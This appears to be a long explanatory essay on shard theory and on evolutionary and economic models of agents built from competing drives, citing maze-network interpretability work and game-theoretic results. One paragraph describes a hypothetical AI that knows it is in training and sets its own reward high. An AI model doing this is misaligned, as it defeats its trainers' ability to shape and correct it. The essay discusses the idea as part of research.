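Bidding alone doesn't distinguish this child from a single-objective agent. If the numbers 2 and 1.5 never changed, she would resemble the jay with fixed weights, and one utility function would describe her preferences. Shard theory differs in predicting that the numbers change with context. With the pouch out of sight, the juice shard might add only 0.5, even if the child knows where the juice is and can reach it just as easily. She would then choose the adult about 73% of the time.

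Pope and Turner see this in adults who avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A shopper with fixed weights on sweets, health and leisure could decide at the entrance what to buy and then walk down any aisle she liked. Avoiding the aisle makes sense if she expects the sight of sweets to strengthen one of her drives. A single utility function might also explain her behavior if it included a penalty for resisting temptation, but the penalty would have to depend on what she could see, and that dependence is most of what shard theory set out to explain.

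Drives may also affect which plans come to mind. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope imagined asking someone what happens if an experimenter punishes groups of beetles for breeding too fast. People tend to guess that the beetles will nobly hold back, although evolutionary biology doesn't predict this. Pope takes the guess as a sign that human values bias which ideas people generate, before they compare any.

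Pope and Turner think most shards pursue a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does, though some may become sophisticated enough to plan around future temptations. They reject the picture of shards as little people arguing inside a head. A juice shard does not influence most decisions, whereas a subagent with a full utility function can rank any two outcomes, including ones it has never encountered. The juice shard also shares its world model and planner with all the other shards.

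This boundary is less firm than it sounds. People in a bad mood recall bad memories more easily, which suggests that different drives may come with somewhat different pictures of the world. Other theorists also allow for subagents that stay inactive most of the time, and these are hard to distinguish from large shards.

### Why reward would not become the goal

When the baby drinks, her brain strengthens the activity that got her the juice, which concerned a pouch, an arm and a mouth. She wasn't thinking about her own reward circuit, so her brain didn't strengthen any thought of it. If someone later offers to stimulate the circuit with a wire, her juice shard will weigh against accepting, because she would drink less juice.

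This would explain why many people avoid heroin even though they believe it would feel extremely good. They foresee that the drug would create a new drive that crowds out what they care about now. Shard theory predicts that a drive for pleasure, which is clearly strong in some people, will be one among several.

The argument is weaker for a learner that understands how it learns. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes an AI that knows it is in training, has a strong built-in drive to explore, and becomes curious about setting its own reward to a high value. If it manages to do this, the next update may teach it to care about the reward itself. This scenario requires eight conditions to all be true, but each seems reasonable.

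Some AI systems are also designed with a part that scores possible futures. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar board games, uses one to guide its search. A defender of shard theory replied that a score can be a tool without being the system's purpose. Most of a chess program's computation concerns things like pressure on the opponent's queen.

### What the brain is born with

Applied to people, shard theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out close to random and that the brain learns its concepts from experience. If so, genes can't directly make a person fear death, because they can't specify which neurons will come to represent death. They can only supply cruder triggers, such as sugar on the tongue. On AXRP, Pope accepted that genes set the starting layout of the cortex and directly specify a few behaviours, but he thinks this layout carries little information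 about behaviour.

Critics point out that many values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. Defenders answer that genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying the attitudes it ends up with. Mathematical ability is also heritable, for example, but it is unlikely that genes encode a knowledge of algebra.

Some animal behaviour is hard to explain by learning from reward alone. Hormonal changes in pregnancy lead a first-time mother to groom and care for her young immediately, before any reward could have taught her to. Rats short of salt are drawn to cues for extremely salty water. A defender of shard theory conceded that hard-wired explanations fit both cases better than a version of the theory that relies only on reward and prediction.

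Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts much of the starting assumption, and Pope and Turner took a strong form of it from him. In his model, a large part of the brain learns from scratch, while a much smaller part, which he calls the steering subsystem, contains innate circuits that guide the learning. In his account of disgust, the facial reaction is innate and the concept is learned. People also learn most of what disgusts them, but this learned part works with a brainstem circuit that receives tastes and smells directly, so a foul taste can cause disgust without any learning.

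Byrnes more or less agrees that only rewards, learning rules and a few reactions are innate. The remaining dispute is over how elaborate the innate signals are, which affects how many drives to expect. If evolution gave people dozens of separate rewards, their many drives may reflect those rewards, and a program trained on a single reward might then end up with a single goal. Researchers can settle this by studying artificial learners, whose designers choose the reward, but not by studying humans, because nobody has a full list of their innate rewards.

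### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, and there was nothing else to collect.

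Mini and colleagues then used mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time and otherwise often headed for the corner. A statistical model that used three distances predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The choice therefore depended partly on the layout.

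The straight-line distance to the cheese is especially useful for telling the two views apart. It helped predict the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. If the network simply wanted cheese and disliked walking, the straight-line distance through the walls should have made no further difference, because each maze has only one direct route between any two squares. But the network was more likely to go to cheese that looked close, much as shoppers are more likely to buy sweets they can see.

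The team also examined the network's internal activity. About halfway through the network, this activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. Eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

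They then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, to a high value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching spot in the maze. They measured the effect by averaging the probabilities the network gave to each step towards the target. On small mazes the average was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving real cheese to the target worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

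In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. When they subtracted that pattern while the network was choosing its moves, it became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there. Making both changes together produced both effects, which suggests that the two pulls were at least partly separate. But adding the cheese pattern didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it avoid the corner.

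The study is good evidence that one reward can leave an agent that learns alone with two context-dependent drives. The agent's behaviour at the forks supports this more strongly than the eleven channels do, because an agent whose only drive was to reach the cheese would also need to track where the cheese was.

The larger limitation is that the cheese and the corner always went together in training, so the reward never corrected the network's drive toward the corner. Ruthenis would expect that drive to fade as training became more varied, and the researchers who trained these networks found that more varied cheese positions reduced the problem. The maze network therefore shows how several drives can form, but not that they survive broad training.

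### Tests since the maze study

A later project trained a smaller network on a game in which it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that without the locks, when the network could walk straight to the gem, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Shard theory predicts this kind of behavior, in which an agent keeps pursuing something that was useful only as a means after it has stopped being useful.

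The inside of the network fits the idea of separate drives less well. Mini and colleagues had found channels for cheese, but this network used the same channels for all three keys and the gem, at different levels of activity. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52% of trials. Several drives seen in behaviour may therefore share one mechanism with different settings. This is compatible with shard theory, which defines a shard by its history and effects, but researchers can't expect to find each shard in its own place in the network. The thesis covers one game and mostly one saved version of the network, and these edits pushed the network into states that it doesn't normally reach.

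Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the order of training matters. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training programmes, and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals learned early could persist and influence those learned later. Shard theory predicts this, because an early drive affects what an agent does and therefore what it gets rewarded for. Brown and Young also found that salient features drove behaviour in new settings. Both results support the idea that an agent's history matters as well as its reward. However, an old goal can outlast its training without competing with a new one for control.

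Learning from reward can also produce planning as well as reflexes. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes work from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers found that an agent had learned a complex form of long-range planning, even though its training method included no explicit planning. Such planning could serve one goal or several, so the result doesn't favour either view.

### Does the theory predict enough?

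If a shard is whatever past reward has strengthened, it isn't surprising that trained agents have shards. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* makes this complaint about networks trained with policy gradients, where rewarded actions become more likely almost by definition. The definition also leaves out some habits that training strengthens. An agent may do something useless just before a reward, and the update will strengthen that action too. The resulting habit influences the agent but isn't part of a shard, because a shard consists of computations that helped to obtain reward. Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

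Pope and Turner reply that shard theory does rule some things out. In their invented example, people become timid near tall sunflowers. Shard theory correctly implies that this doesn't happen, because no ordinary history of rewards would connect sunflowers with timidity. They apply the same reasoning to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Obedience depended strongly on the setting, as one would expect if years of rewards from parents and teachers had tied it to signs of authority.

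These examples show less than Pope and Turner want, because the two already knew the behavior they were explaining. They admit that they couldn't have predicted Milgram's obedience rate. They also report a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their explanation of why people stick with failing plans, and suggest that they may have applied the theory wrongly. If every failed prediction can be blamed on misapplying the theory, the theory is hard to test on creatures whose rewards nobody has recorded.

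Artificial learners allow a fairer test because researchers can choose the rewards and record their predictions before seeing the results. The forum version of the maze study, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, followed an earlier post about predictions for what such work would find. A harder test would start with two drives that had always favored the same actions during training, then vary the training until they favored different ones. Shard theory would gain support if both drives kept their influence in the situations where they had formed. Ruthenis would expect the drive that no longer earned reward to disappear.

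Even a clear success might not carry over to more capable systems. In a March 2026 forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor thought the theory describes current language models fairly well, and describes animals better than adult humans. They expect systems that reflect more on their own motives to become maximisers or to start treating reward as their goal.

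## The case that evolution favours minds made of competing parts

Shard theory attributes competing drives to an individual's history of rewards. Other researchers have asked whether natural selection would build an animal out of competing parts. This seems unlikely, because selection favours only fitness, and an animal whose hunger and fear conflict appears to waste effort that a single decision process would save.

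In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Some explanations of inner conflict assume that the parts have different evolutionary interests, as genes from the mother and the father sometimes do. In Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, conflict can arise without such differences, even when selection acts only on the whole.

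### How limited resources can make conflict useful

An invented example shows how a limit could have this effect. A jay has to decide whether to enter a clearing, where food and danger can each be at any of ten levels. The jay does best if it enters only when the food level is higher than the danger level. A brain that stored the right choice for every combination would need 100 entries.

Suppose the brain has room for only 20 entries. It could split them equally between two circuits. One circuit turns the amount of food into a push towards the clearing, and the other turns the amount of danger into a push away from it. The stronger push wins, and the bird stays out if they are equal. The bird makes the right choice in all 100 cases with a fifth of the memory.

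Neither circuit responds to the other. The food circuit pushes the bird towards the clearing even when a hawk is sitting there, and would get the bird killed if it alone controlled the bird's behaviour. Making it switch off in dangerous places would require giving it information about danger, which would take up more memory. Selection acting on the whole bird would therefore keep two circuits that constantly oppose each other.

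Yet this bird, like the jay with fixed weights, has a single utility function, in which entering the clearing is worth the food level minus the danger level. To show that competing parts keep an animal from having one overall objective, we need cases in which the parts together make choices that no agent with a single objective would make.

Parts of a brain may also compete for energy. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems with different tasks. Each system has information about its own needs that the coordinator lacks. A system that served only its own task would then benefit from overstating its needs. This is a problem for Sterelny's view that the parts of one body have no reason to deceive each other, since a shared fate may not be enough to keep their signals honest.

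### A separate learner for each need

Computer scientists save memory in a similar way with modular reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning covers methods that train a program by reward. A standard learner estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. A modular learner has one part that makes these estimates for food, another for safety, and so on. In a common version it adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total:

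Q(s, a) = Q₁(s₁, a) + Q₂(s₂, a) + …

Here a is the action, s is the whole situation, and s₁ is the portion of it that matters to the first need.

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that each extra need multiplies the work of a standard learner but only adds to the work of a modular one. If there are six needs, each with ten possible levels, a standard learner faces a million combined situations, while a modular learner faces six separate sets of ten.

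Zhang and colleagues used this method to model how 25 people walked through a virtual room measuring 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The room contained a path, blue spheres to collect and red cubes to avoid, and which of these mattered depended on the instructions. In the model, an object with reward r at distance d has the value rγᵈ, where γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the value fades with distance. With separate estimates of r and γ for each part of the task, the model predicted the walkers' routes with high accuracy. This shows that a few simple drives can account for fairly complex behaviour when no other agents are in the room, though it doesn't show that the walkers' brains contained separate modules for these drives.

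Giving each need its own γ can make an agent reverse its preferences. Suppose food is worth 10 to a jay, with γ = 0.5, and shelter is worth 6, with γ = 0.9. When both are three steps away, food scores 1.25 and shelter about 4.4, so the jay plans to take shelter. When both are within reach, food scores 10 and shelter 6, so it eats instead. Its ranking of the two has changed even though it has learned nothing new. An agent with one fixed utility function over those results would have stuck to its plan.

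Adding up separate estimates can also fail badly, because each part's estimate is calculated as if that part will be in control from the next step onwards. Suppose a jay stands between insects to the west and berries to the east, each worth 10, and going to one means losing the other. Flying in either direction scores 10 + 0 = 10. Waiting one step scores 9 + 9 = 18, with γ = 0.9 for both parts, because each estimate includes getting that part's food on the next step. The jay therefore waits, and because the sum is the same at every step, it keeps waiting until it starves. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the objects in the room change independently of each other.

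Letting one part decide at a time would get the jay moving, because a score of 10 for flying west beats a score of 9 for waiting. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist, built a simulated creature that works this way. Its "Food" and "Hide" agents each propose an action and give it a number, and the creature takes the action with the highest number. Hide always proposes the same action with the same number, and has no information about why it sometimes loses. The creature still forages well, because Food's number changes with the situation.

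However, this creature can't compromise. In the earlier table, the clearing scored 8 for food and 2 for safety, the thicket scored 2 and 8, and the forest edge scored 6 on both. A jay that adds the scores with equal weights chooses the edge, with a total of 12, but one that follows the single highest score always goes to the clearing or the thicket. Modular designs therefore save memory but make some mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on how the design resolves conflicts between its parts.

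### Do modular learners do better?

Dulberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Their simulated agents had to maintain homeostasis, keeping several internal quantities within healthy limits, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar. Both kinds of agent learned with neural networks. The modular agents had a subagent for each need, while the "monolithic" agents used a single measure of success for all their needs.

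The modular agents were much better at meeting their overall needs, and they coped well when the environment changed and when the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient representation, which fits the arithmetic of six needs, and partly to the way the modular agents explored without the forced trials that designers often have to add.

For example, a jay eats until thirst becomes its strongest need, then flies off to drink and may pass a new supply of insects on the way. If its usual feeding place later runs out of food, it already knows of another. The conflict between its needs has taken it to places it had not planned to explore.

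However, the modular agents also had the advantage that their subagents learned from separate measures of success. If a jay's food store rises by 3 points while its water level falls by 3, a learner that sees only the total gets no sign that anything happened, while separate scores show both changes. The comparison would be fairer if the monolithic learner received the same separate scores and had a good method of exploration. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from competition between subagents and how much from better feedback.

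The result still seriously challenges the idea that one overall goal needs one overall decision-maker. The designers' single goal was a body with all its needs met, and subagents that each pursued one need achieved it better than agents that each pursued all of them. The explanation depends on conflicting needs and a changing world, not on the presence of other agents.

### Rewards for means as well as ends

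Animals also lack knowledge that selection can't easily give them. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake when evolutionary success depends only on descendants. They show that an agent with a perfect understanding of causes and odds would do best if it cared only about its expected number of descendants, because a liking for steak, for example, would sometimes lead it to eat when doing so lowered that number.

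Robson argued that such likings evolved because each individual has too few offspring to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels point instead to the difficulty of building knowledge into a brain. Random mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but it is vastly harder for it to produce a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on health. A person also cannot work out from a lifetime of good harvests that a famine may come next year.

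In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It gets a signal about each probability and has to interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is much more reliable than the other. Survival gives it a utility of 1, and accepting the option gives it a bonus of y whatever happens next. It therefore accepts when

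y + (its estimate of p) > (its estimate of q)

Selection adjusts y. At the best value, accepting and rejecting are equally good on average in the cases where the agent can't decide between them.

In one example, p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it correctly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1. Without a bonus, the agent rejects too many good meals and survives half the time. A liking for food partly makes up for not knowing q, and the best bonus, 1/3, raises the survival rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would need no bonus and would survive about 55.6% of the time.

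The size of a bonus therefore depends on the agent's errors in borderline cases, not just on how valuable the food is. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, selection need not make courtship enjoyable. If an animal has almost no useful information about an action, selection may remove the animal's control over it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can stop themselves blinking for only a few seconds.

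### Why a visible steak is harder to refuse

One bonus can't suit every situation. People can often judge whether a hunting trip is dangerous, because they can see where the animals and predators are this year. They are worse at judging whether they can safely leave a meal uneaten. Selection should therefore favour people who follow their own judgement about hunting but feel a stronger urge to eat food in front of them.

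Samuelson and Swinkels show that a penalty for refusing visible food can do this. In one example, the best design gives an agent 1/8 for eating a steak and takes away 1/4 for leaving a visible one uneaten, on a scale where survival is worth 1. The push to eat a steak within reach is then 3/8, three times the push to go and hunt for one. This design improves people's survival, but it also makes them sometimes wish the steak weren't there. Someone who is sure of keeping to a diet may still avoid the steakhouse, because refusing the steak would be unpleasant.

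The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle has the same problem. Shard theory attributes it to past rewards that tied her liking for sweets to the sight of them. On Samuelson and Swinkels's account, selection could have built the penalty for resisting into her from birth. Both explanations could be true of her.

They differ more on whether she has a single objective. The agent in the steak example has one fixed utility function of three numbers, as long as the description of each outcome includes whether a steak was in sight. It feels torn, yet it chooses consistently. The function is simple enough to predict the agent's behaviour in a new restaurant. If selection had to add another correction for every kind of food and setting, the function would become so long that it would be better to describe the agent as having several drives. The model shows why some corrections are useful, but not how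 many a real animal has.

Some of these built-in drives may also resist new information. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where a snake kills one visitor in 1,000 and the others notice nothing. Someone who crossed it 1,000 times would have only about a 37% chance of surviving, yet every safe crossing would make the swamp seem safer. A poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 is more dangerous the first time, but it makes the survivors ill, so they stop eating it. Selection should therefore make people more afraid of snakes than of mushrooms, and keep them afraid of snakes even after someone tells them that a particular swamp is safe. A person's strong belief that the swamp is safe can then conflict with a strong fear of it, which evolved because such beliefs were often wrong.

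Selection might even separate the values that guide choices from the satisfaction that follows them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from the finding that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring. In their model, evolution favours adjusting how good things feel based on past experience, but an agent that foresaw the adjustment might make worse choices. For example, it might avoid a feast because ordinary meals would be disappointing afterwards. Using one scale to choose and another to judge the results reduces this problem, although the agent could still make all its choices on a single scale.

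### Spare parts that disagree

Mutations can damage the decision process itself. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares how well two designs survive this damage. Both have three modules. In the unitary design, all the modules connect directly with each other and together produce one action. In the modular design, two modules work separately as advisers, and each recommends an action. The third module compares these with an action of its own and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to it.

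Every harmful mutation affects what the animal does in the unitary design, but many have no effect in the modular design. If a mutation changes one adviser, the picker can still follow the other. If a mutation changes the picker while both advisers are right, either choice is still right.

| Harmful mutations | Number that affect the unitary design | Number that affect the modular design |
|---|---|---|
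| One, in an adviser | 1 | 0 |
| Two, both in the same adviser | 2 | 0 |
| One in each adviser | 2 | 1 |
| One in each of the three modules | 3 | At most 1 |

In a numerical example from Bisin and Iantchev, an undamaged animal leaves 1.03 offspring, and a mutation that affects its action reduces this by 2%. If we apply those numbers to the last row, the unitary animal leaves about 0.97 offspring and the modular animal leaves at least 1.009, so the unitary line shrinks while the modular line grows.

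The general proof relies on several assumptions. Mutations are rare enough that two never occur in the same period, and harmful ones are at least as common as repairs. Each type mates only with its own type, so sexual reproduction doesn't mix designs. The economists treat random mating separately. The unitary design uses at least as much energy as the design with competing parts, because it has more connections. To support this, the economists cite an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for over three quarters of the brain's energy use. But the unitary design is also at least as precise, where precision is the ability to respond to small changes in the environment.

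In a stable environment, the modular population grows faster in the long run from any starting point, even if the two designs use the same amount of energy. In an environment with small fluctuations that only the unitary design can detect, the modular animals carry on as if nothing had changed. They still win if their precision is above a critical level, because they save energy and withstand mutations better. Below that level, the unitary animals win.

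The numerical example also shows how common inner conflict could become. After many generations in a constant environment, 63% of the modular animals had modules that disagreed, but almost all of them still chose the right action. When the environment switched back and forth every generation, 78% had modules that disagreed, and between 45% and 90% of the population chose the wrong action in any one generation. Some animals' brains contained the right answer for each environment, but the animals took a middling action in both.

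Bisin and Iantchev conclude that conflict has value in a changing environment because it diversifies the population. When conditions switch, some animals already behave correctly and others need only a few mutations to do so. This resembles Robson's result on shared risks, in which a population does better if one drought can't ruin everyone. But their argument shows only that no single type takes over while the environment keeps switching, not that conflict helps the animals that have it. Most of the conflict in the example also appears in the constant environment, where it is damage that doesn't reduce fitness, so selection doesn't remove it.

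The modular design also has an advantage that owes little to competition. Its two advisers start out with the same correct recommendation, so one is a spare, which the unitary design lacks. An engineer who wanted a reliable single-objective controller could build two copies of it and add a switch, and the copies would disagree only when one of them broke. If an animal were built this way, its parts would conflict because one was faulty, even though both served the same objective.

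Simulations in which the design itself could evolve provide some support for this view. Bisin and Iantchev describe work by Cangelosi, Parisi and Nolfi, whose simulated organisms had to eat when hungry and drink when thirsty. The best-adapted networks contained a food module, a water module and a motivational unit that switched between them. Nobody had required that arrangement, so it is better evidence for specialised parts than a comparison between two designs chosen by a modeller.

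How far such an animal departs from a single objective depends on the picker. Bisin and Iantchev use their design to approximate an older economic model of self-control, in which a farsighted "planner" restrains a "doer" who cares only about the present. Suppose a person has $100 to spend over two years, and the picker, which takes both years into account, prefers to spend $50 in the first. If the advisers recommend $60 and $85, the picker chooses $60 because it is closer to $50. The advisers only limit the picker's options, so with enough of them, the person would act almost exactly like an agent with the picker's objective.

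### Limits on the depth and size of a network

Similar pressures may act on artificial neural networks. Ryan Kidd's forum post *Selection processes for subagents*, which he describes as rough thoughts, suggests several ways training might produce subagents.

One argument concerns depth. A neural network passes information through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. Brains face a similar limit when they have to act quickly. Suppose an animal needs three steps to plan a fight and three to plan an escape, but learns a predator's speed only one step before it must act. It has to prepare both plans in parallel, then choose between them once it knows the speed. Kidd expects this to favour separate planners only if the two plans have little in common and each takes a lot of work. To test the idea, he proposes withholding the decisive fact from a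 network until its last layer and checking whether two planners form in the earlier ones.

Training may also favour several small circuits over one large one because of their size. A small circuit needs only a few of a network's parameters, or internal numbers, to have suitable values, so many more possible networks contain it. Suppose four small circuits need 20 parameters in total, one large circuit that does the same work needs 30, and each parameter has a one in ten chance of being suitable. The four small circuits would then occur in ten billion times as many networks as the large one. Training doesn't pick networks at random, but Kidd suspects that it is more likely to find circuits that occur in more networks. It might never reach the large circuit, even if that circuit did the job slightly better.

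Goals that change one part at a time could have a similar effect. If an animal always needs food but faces predators only in some periods, adding a separate system for avoiding predators may be easier than rebuilding the one that finds food. A later mutation that damages one system would also leave the other working, much as in Bisin and Iantchev's model. Kidd adds that training might favour parts that oppose each other if this improves performance. Engineers already train some networks in pairs, where one learns to produce fake images and the other learns to detect them.

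A commenter on the post proposed a simple problem for testing when work divides well. A network receives two equal-sized groups of numbers and has to find the median of all the numbers. If the groups are {1, 2, 4} and {11, 13, 14}, one part of the network can find the highest number in the first group while another finds the lowest in the second. The median is halfway between them, at 7.5. If the second group is {0, 3, 9}, the same method gives 2, but the true median is 2.5. The more the groups overlap, the more information the parts need to exchange about their numbers.

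This example also shows a gap in the argument. The two parts do different work toward the same goal. Likewise, the planners for fighting and fleeing both serve survival, and neither has a reason to resist when the other is the better choice. Limits on depth and size are good reasons to expect networks to divide their work. But for the parts to be subagents with competing preferences, each would also have to keep pushing for its own result even when that makes the whole network do worse.

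Another commenter suggests that competing preferences could arise because a future state of the world is too complicated to hold in mind, so people can evaluate only a thought about some aspect of it. Someone may want to go to a party when thinking about the friends there, but prefer to stay in when thinking about the journey home. An agent with unlimited attention could consider everything together and reach one verdict, but a limited agent may change its mind depending on what it is thinking about.

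### What rivals might change

These arguments don't require strategic opponents. The designs in Bisin and Iantchev's model compete only through how fast their populations grow. Samuelson and Swinkels mention food guarded by a jealous rival, but the rival affects only the odds, and they assume that a type's success doesn't depend on how common other types are. A lone animal with several needs, a small brain and little built-in knowledge would face the same pressures. The exception is Kidd's suggestion that brains acquire subagents by simulating other creatures.

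Some models do include competitors. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* simulates a population whose members compete for food to survive and reproduce. Each agent can rely on a rigid process that strongly favours eating now or on a flexible one that takes the future into account. But competing for food is different from facing an opponent who looks for weaknesses in how an agent decides.

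Such an opponent could exploit some of the mistakes modular designs make. The jay whose liking for food faded quickly with distance preferred shelter when both were three steps away and food when both were within reach. A trader could charge it for a place in the shelter, then charge it again to exchange that place for food. To avoid this reversal, the jay would need a brain that compared the two needs on one scale over time, which would take extra memory and energy. If such traders were rare, those demands might outweigh the losses they prevented. The modular design's resistance to damage would be harder to exploit, because an animal with one faulty part usually still makes the right choice.

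## Disagreement over what the presence of other agents selects for

If a jay has inconsistent preferences, a trader can exploit it by repeatedly offering swaps that leave it worse off. On its own, this pressure would push animals towards a single objective. But other agents also adjust their behaviour to what they think an animal wants, so an animal can sometimes do better by wanting something other than its own success. Economists have proved theorems about when that happens. Other writers argue that social life can also give an agent competing motives or lead it to replace its goal.

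### Preferences that pay because a rival reacts

Biologists have usually modelled selection as acting directly on behaviour, as if each animal were programmed with a strategy, while economists have usually assumed that people act on their preferences and taken those preferences as given. Over the past three decades some theorists have combined the two approaches, as Alger (2023) recounts in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. In this indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, each agent maximises its own utility function, whatever it is. The results determine the agent's fitness, and utility functions that lead to higher fitness spread through offspring or imitation.

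Suppose two rivals sell the same fruit. If they bring x and y baskets to market, each basket sells for 12 − x − y, so the first rival earns

x(12 − x − y)

Earnings represent fitness in this example. An unbiased seller cares only about earnings, so if the other seller brings y baskets, its best response is to bring (12 − y)/2. A biased seller values each basket at 3 more than the basket earns, perhaps because it overrates its own fruit, so its best response is (15 − y)/2. If each seller can see the other's type, they settle on amounts that neither wants to change.

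| First seller | Second seller | Baskets | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Biased | Biased | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |

The biased seller does better against either type of rival. Against an unbiased rival, it earns 18 where an unbiased seller would earn 16, and against a biased rival, it earns 10 where an unbiased seller would earn 9. The bias therefore spreads through the whole population, even though everyone ends up earning 10 instead of 16.

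The bias spreads because an unbiased rival that sees it brings 3 baskets instead of 4. If sellers can't see each other's type, the rival expects an ordinary opponent and still brings 4. A rare biased seller then brings 5.5 baskets, which sell for 2.5 each, and earns 13.75. Unbiased sellers earn 16 against each other, so the biased type dies out. The bias also hurts a seller with no rival, who earns 33.75 from 7.5 baskets instead of 36 from 6.

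The advantage thus depends on other agents being present and able to detect the bias. The agents may not need to know much about each other, however. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) point out that when an encounter lasts several rounds, play can often settle at the same outcome even if each side only adjusts to what the other has been doing.

### How general the advantage is

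Critics of this approach often complained that its models paired a particular game with a bias chosen to suit it. Heifetz and colleagues answered by proving that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some amount of the bias helps the agent that has it. A family is a bias with an adjustable strength, such as the weight an agent puts on its rival's earnings. A positive weight makes the agent altruistic, and a negative one makes it spiteful.

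The proof compares two effects of a very small bias. The agent moves slightly away from its best behaviour, and its rival reacts. Small moves away from the best behaviour barely lower the agent's payoff. For the fruit sellers, a hidden bias of size t lowers the biased seller's payoff by t²/4, or only about 0.02 for a bias of 0.3. If an unbiased rival can see the same bias, the biased seller gains about 0.38. When the bias is small enough, the rival's reaction almost always changes the agent's payoff more than the agent's own move does, though it can raise or lower it. If a little altruism raises the agent's payoff in some game, a little spite lowers it there.

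It follows that a population under selection for higher payoffs will not settle down to maximising those payoffs. For a family of games like the fruit market, Heifetz and colleagues calculate where it settles instead. With a top price of 12, the long-run bias is

12b²/(4 + 2b − b²)

where b measures how much one agent's output lowers the return on the other's. The formula covers values of b between −1 and 1, and the fruit market is the limiting case b = 1, where the bias settles at 2.4. Each seller then brings 4.8 baskets and earns 11.52. The bias is zero only when b is zero, that is, when neither agent affects the other. It is positive even when b is negative, so that each agent's output helps the other. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives general conditions for where preferences settle and applies them to overconfidence and to preferences that take account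 of other people's results.

The theorem covers choices that agents can vary smoothly, such as how many baskets to bring, but not choices between a few fixed actions, where a slight bias may not be enough to change an agent's action. Larger biases can still matter there, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Heifetz and colleagues report a result by the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) that covers such cases. If players can see each other's preferences, caring only about one's own payoff is not stable in a symmetric game where it leads both players to a worse outcome than they could have reached by acting alike.

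The theorem also assumes that agents see each other's preferences perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend it to imperfect observation in general, because such games usually have many possible outcomes and the theory does not determine which one occurs. In the fruit-market family, where the outcome is unique, biases survive even if agents see each other's preferences with limited error, or can't see them at all in some encounters.

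A more serious objection is that the theorem limits what a newcomer can do. In the settled market, where everyone earns 11.52, a mutant could behave like the others when it met them, but recognise other mutants and agree with them to bring only 3 baskets each. Such mutants would earn 18 apiece when they met each other and 11.52 otherwise, so they would spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how mutants that mimic the residents in this way undermine earlier claims that altruism, spite and similar preferences can be stable. It adds that such strategies can differ from plain utility maximisation in how hard they are to learn and carry out. If recognising one's own type takes a larger brain, the simpler biased seller may still survive.

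### When preferences are hidden

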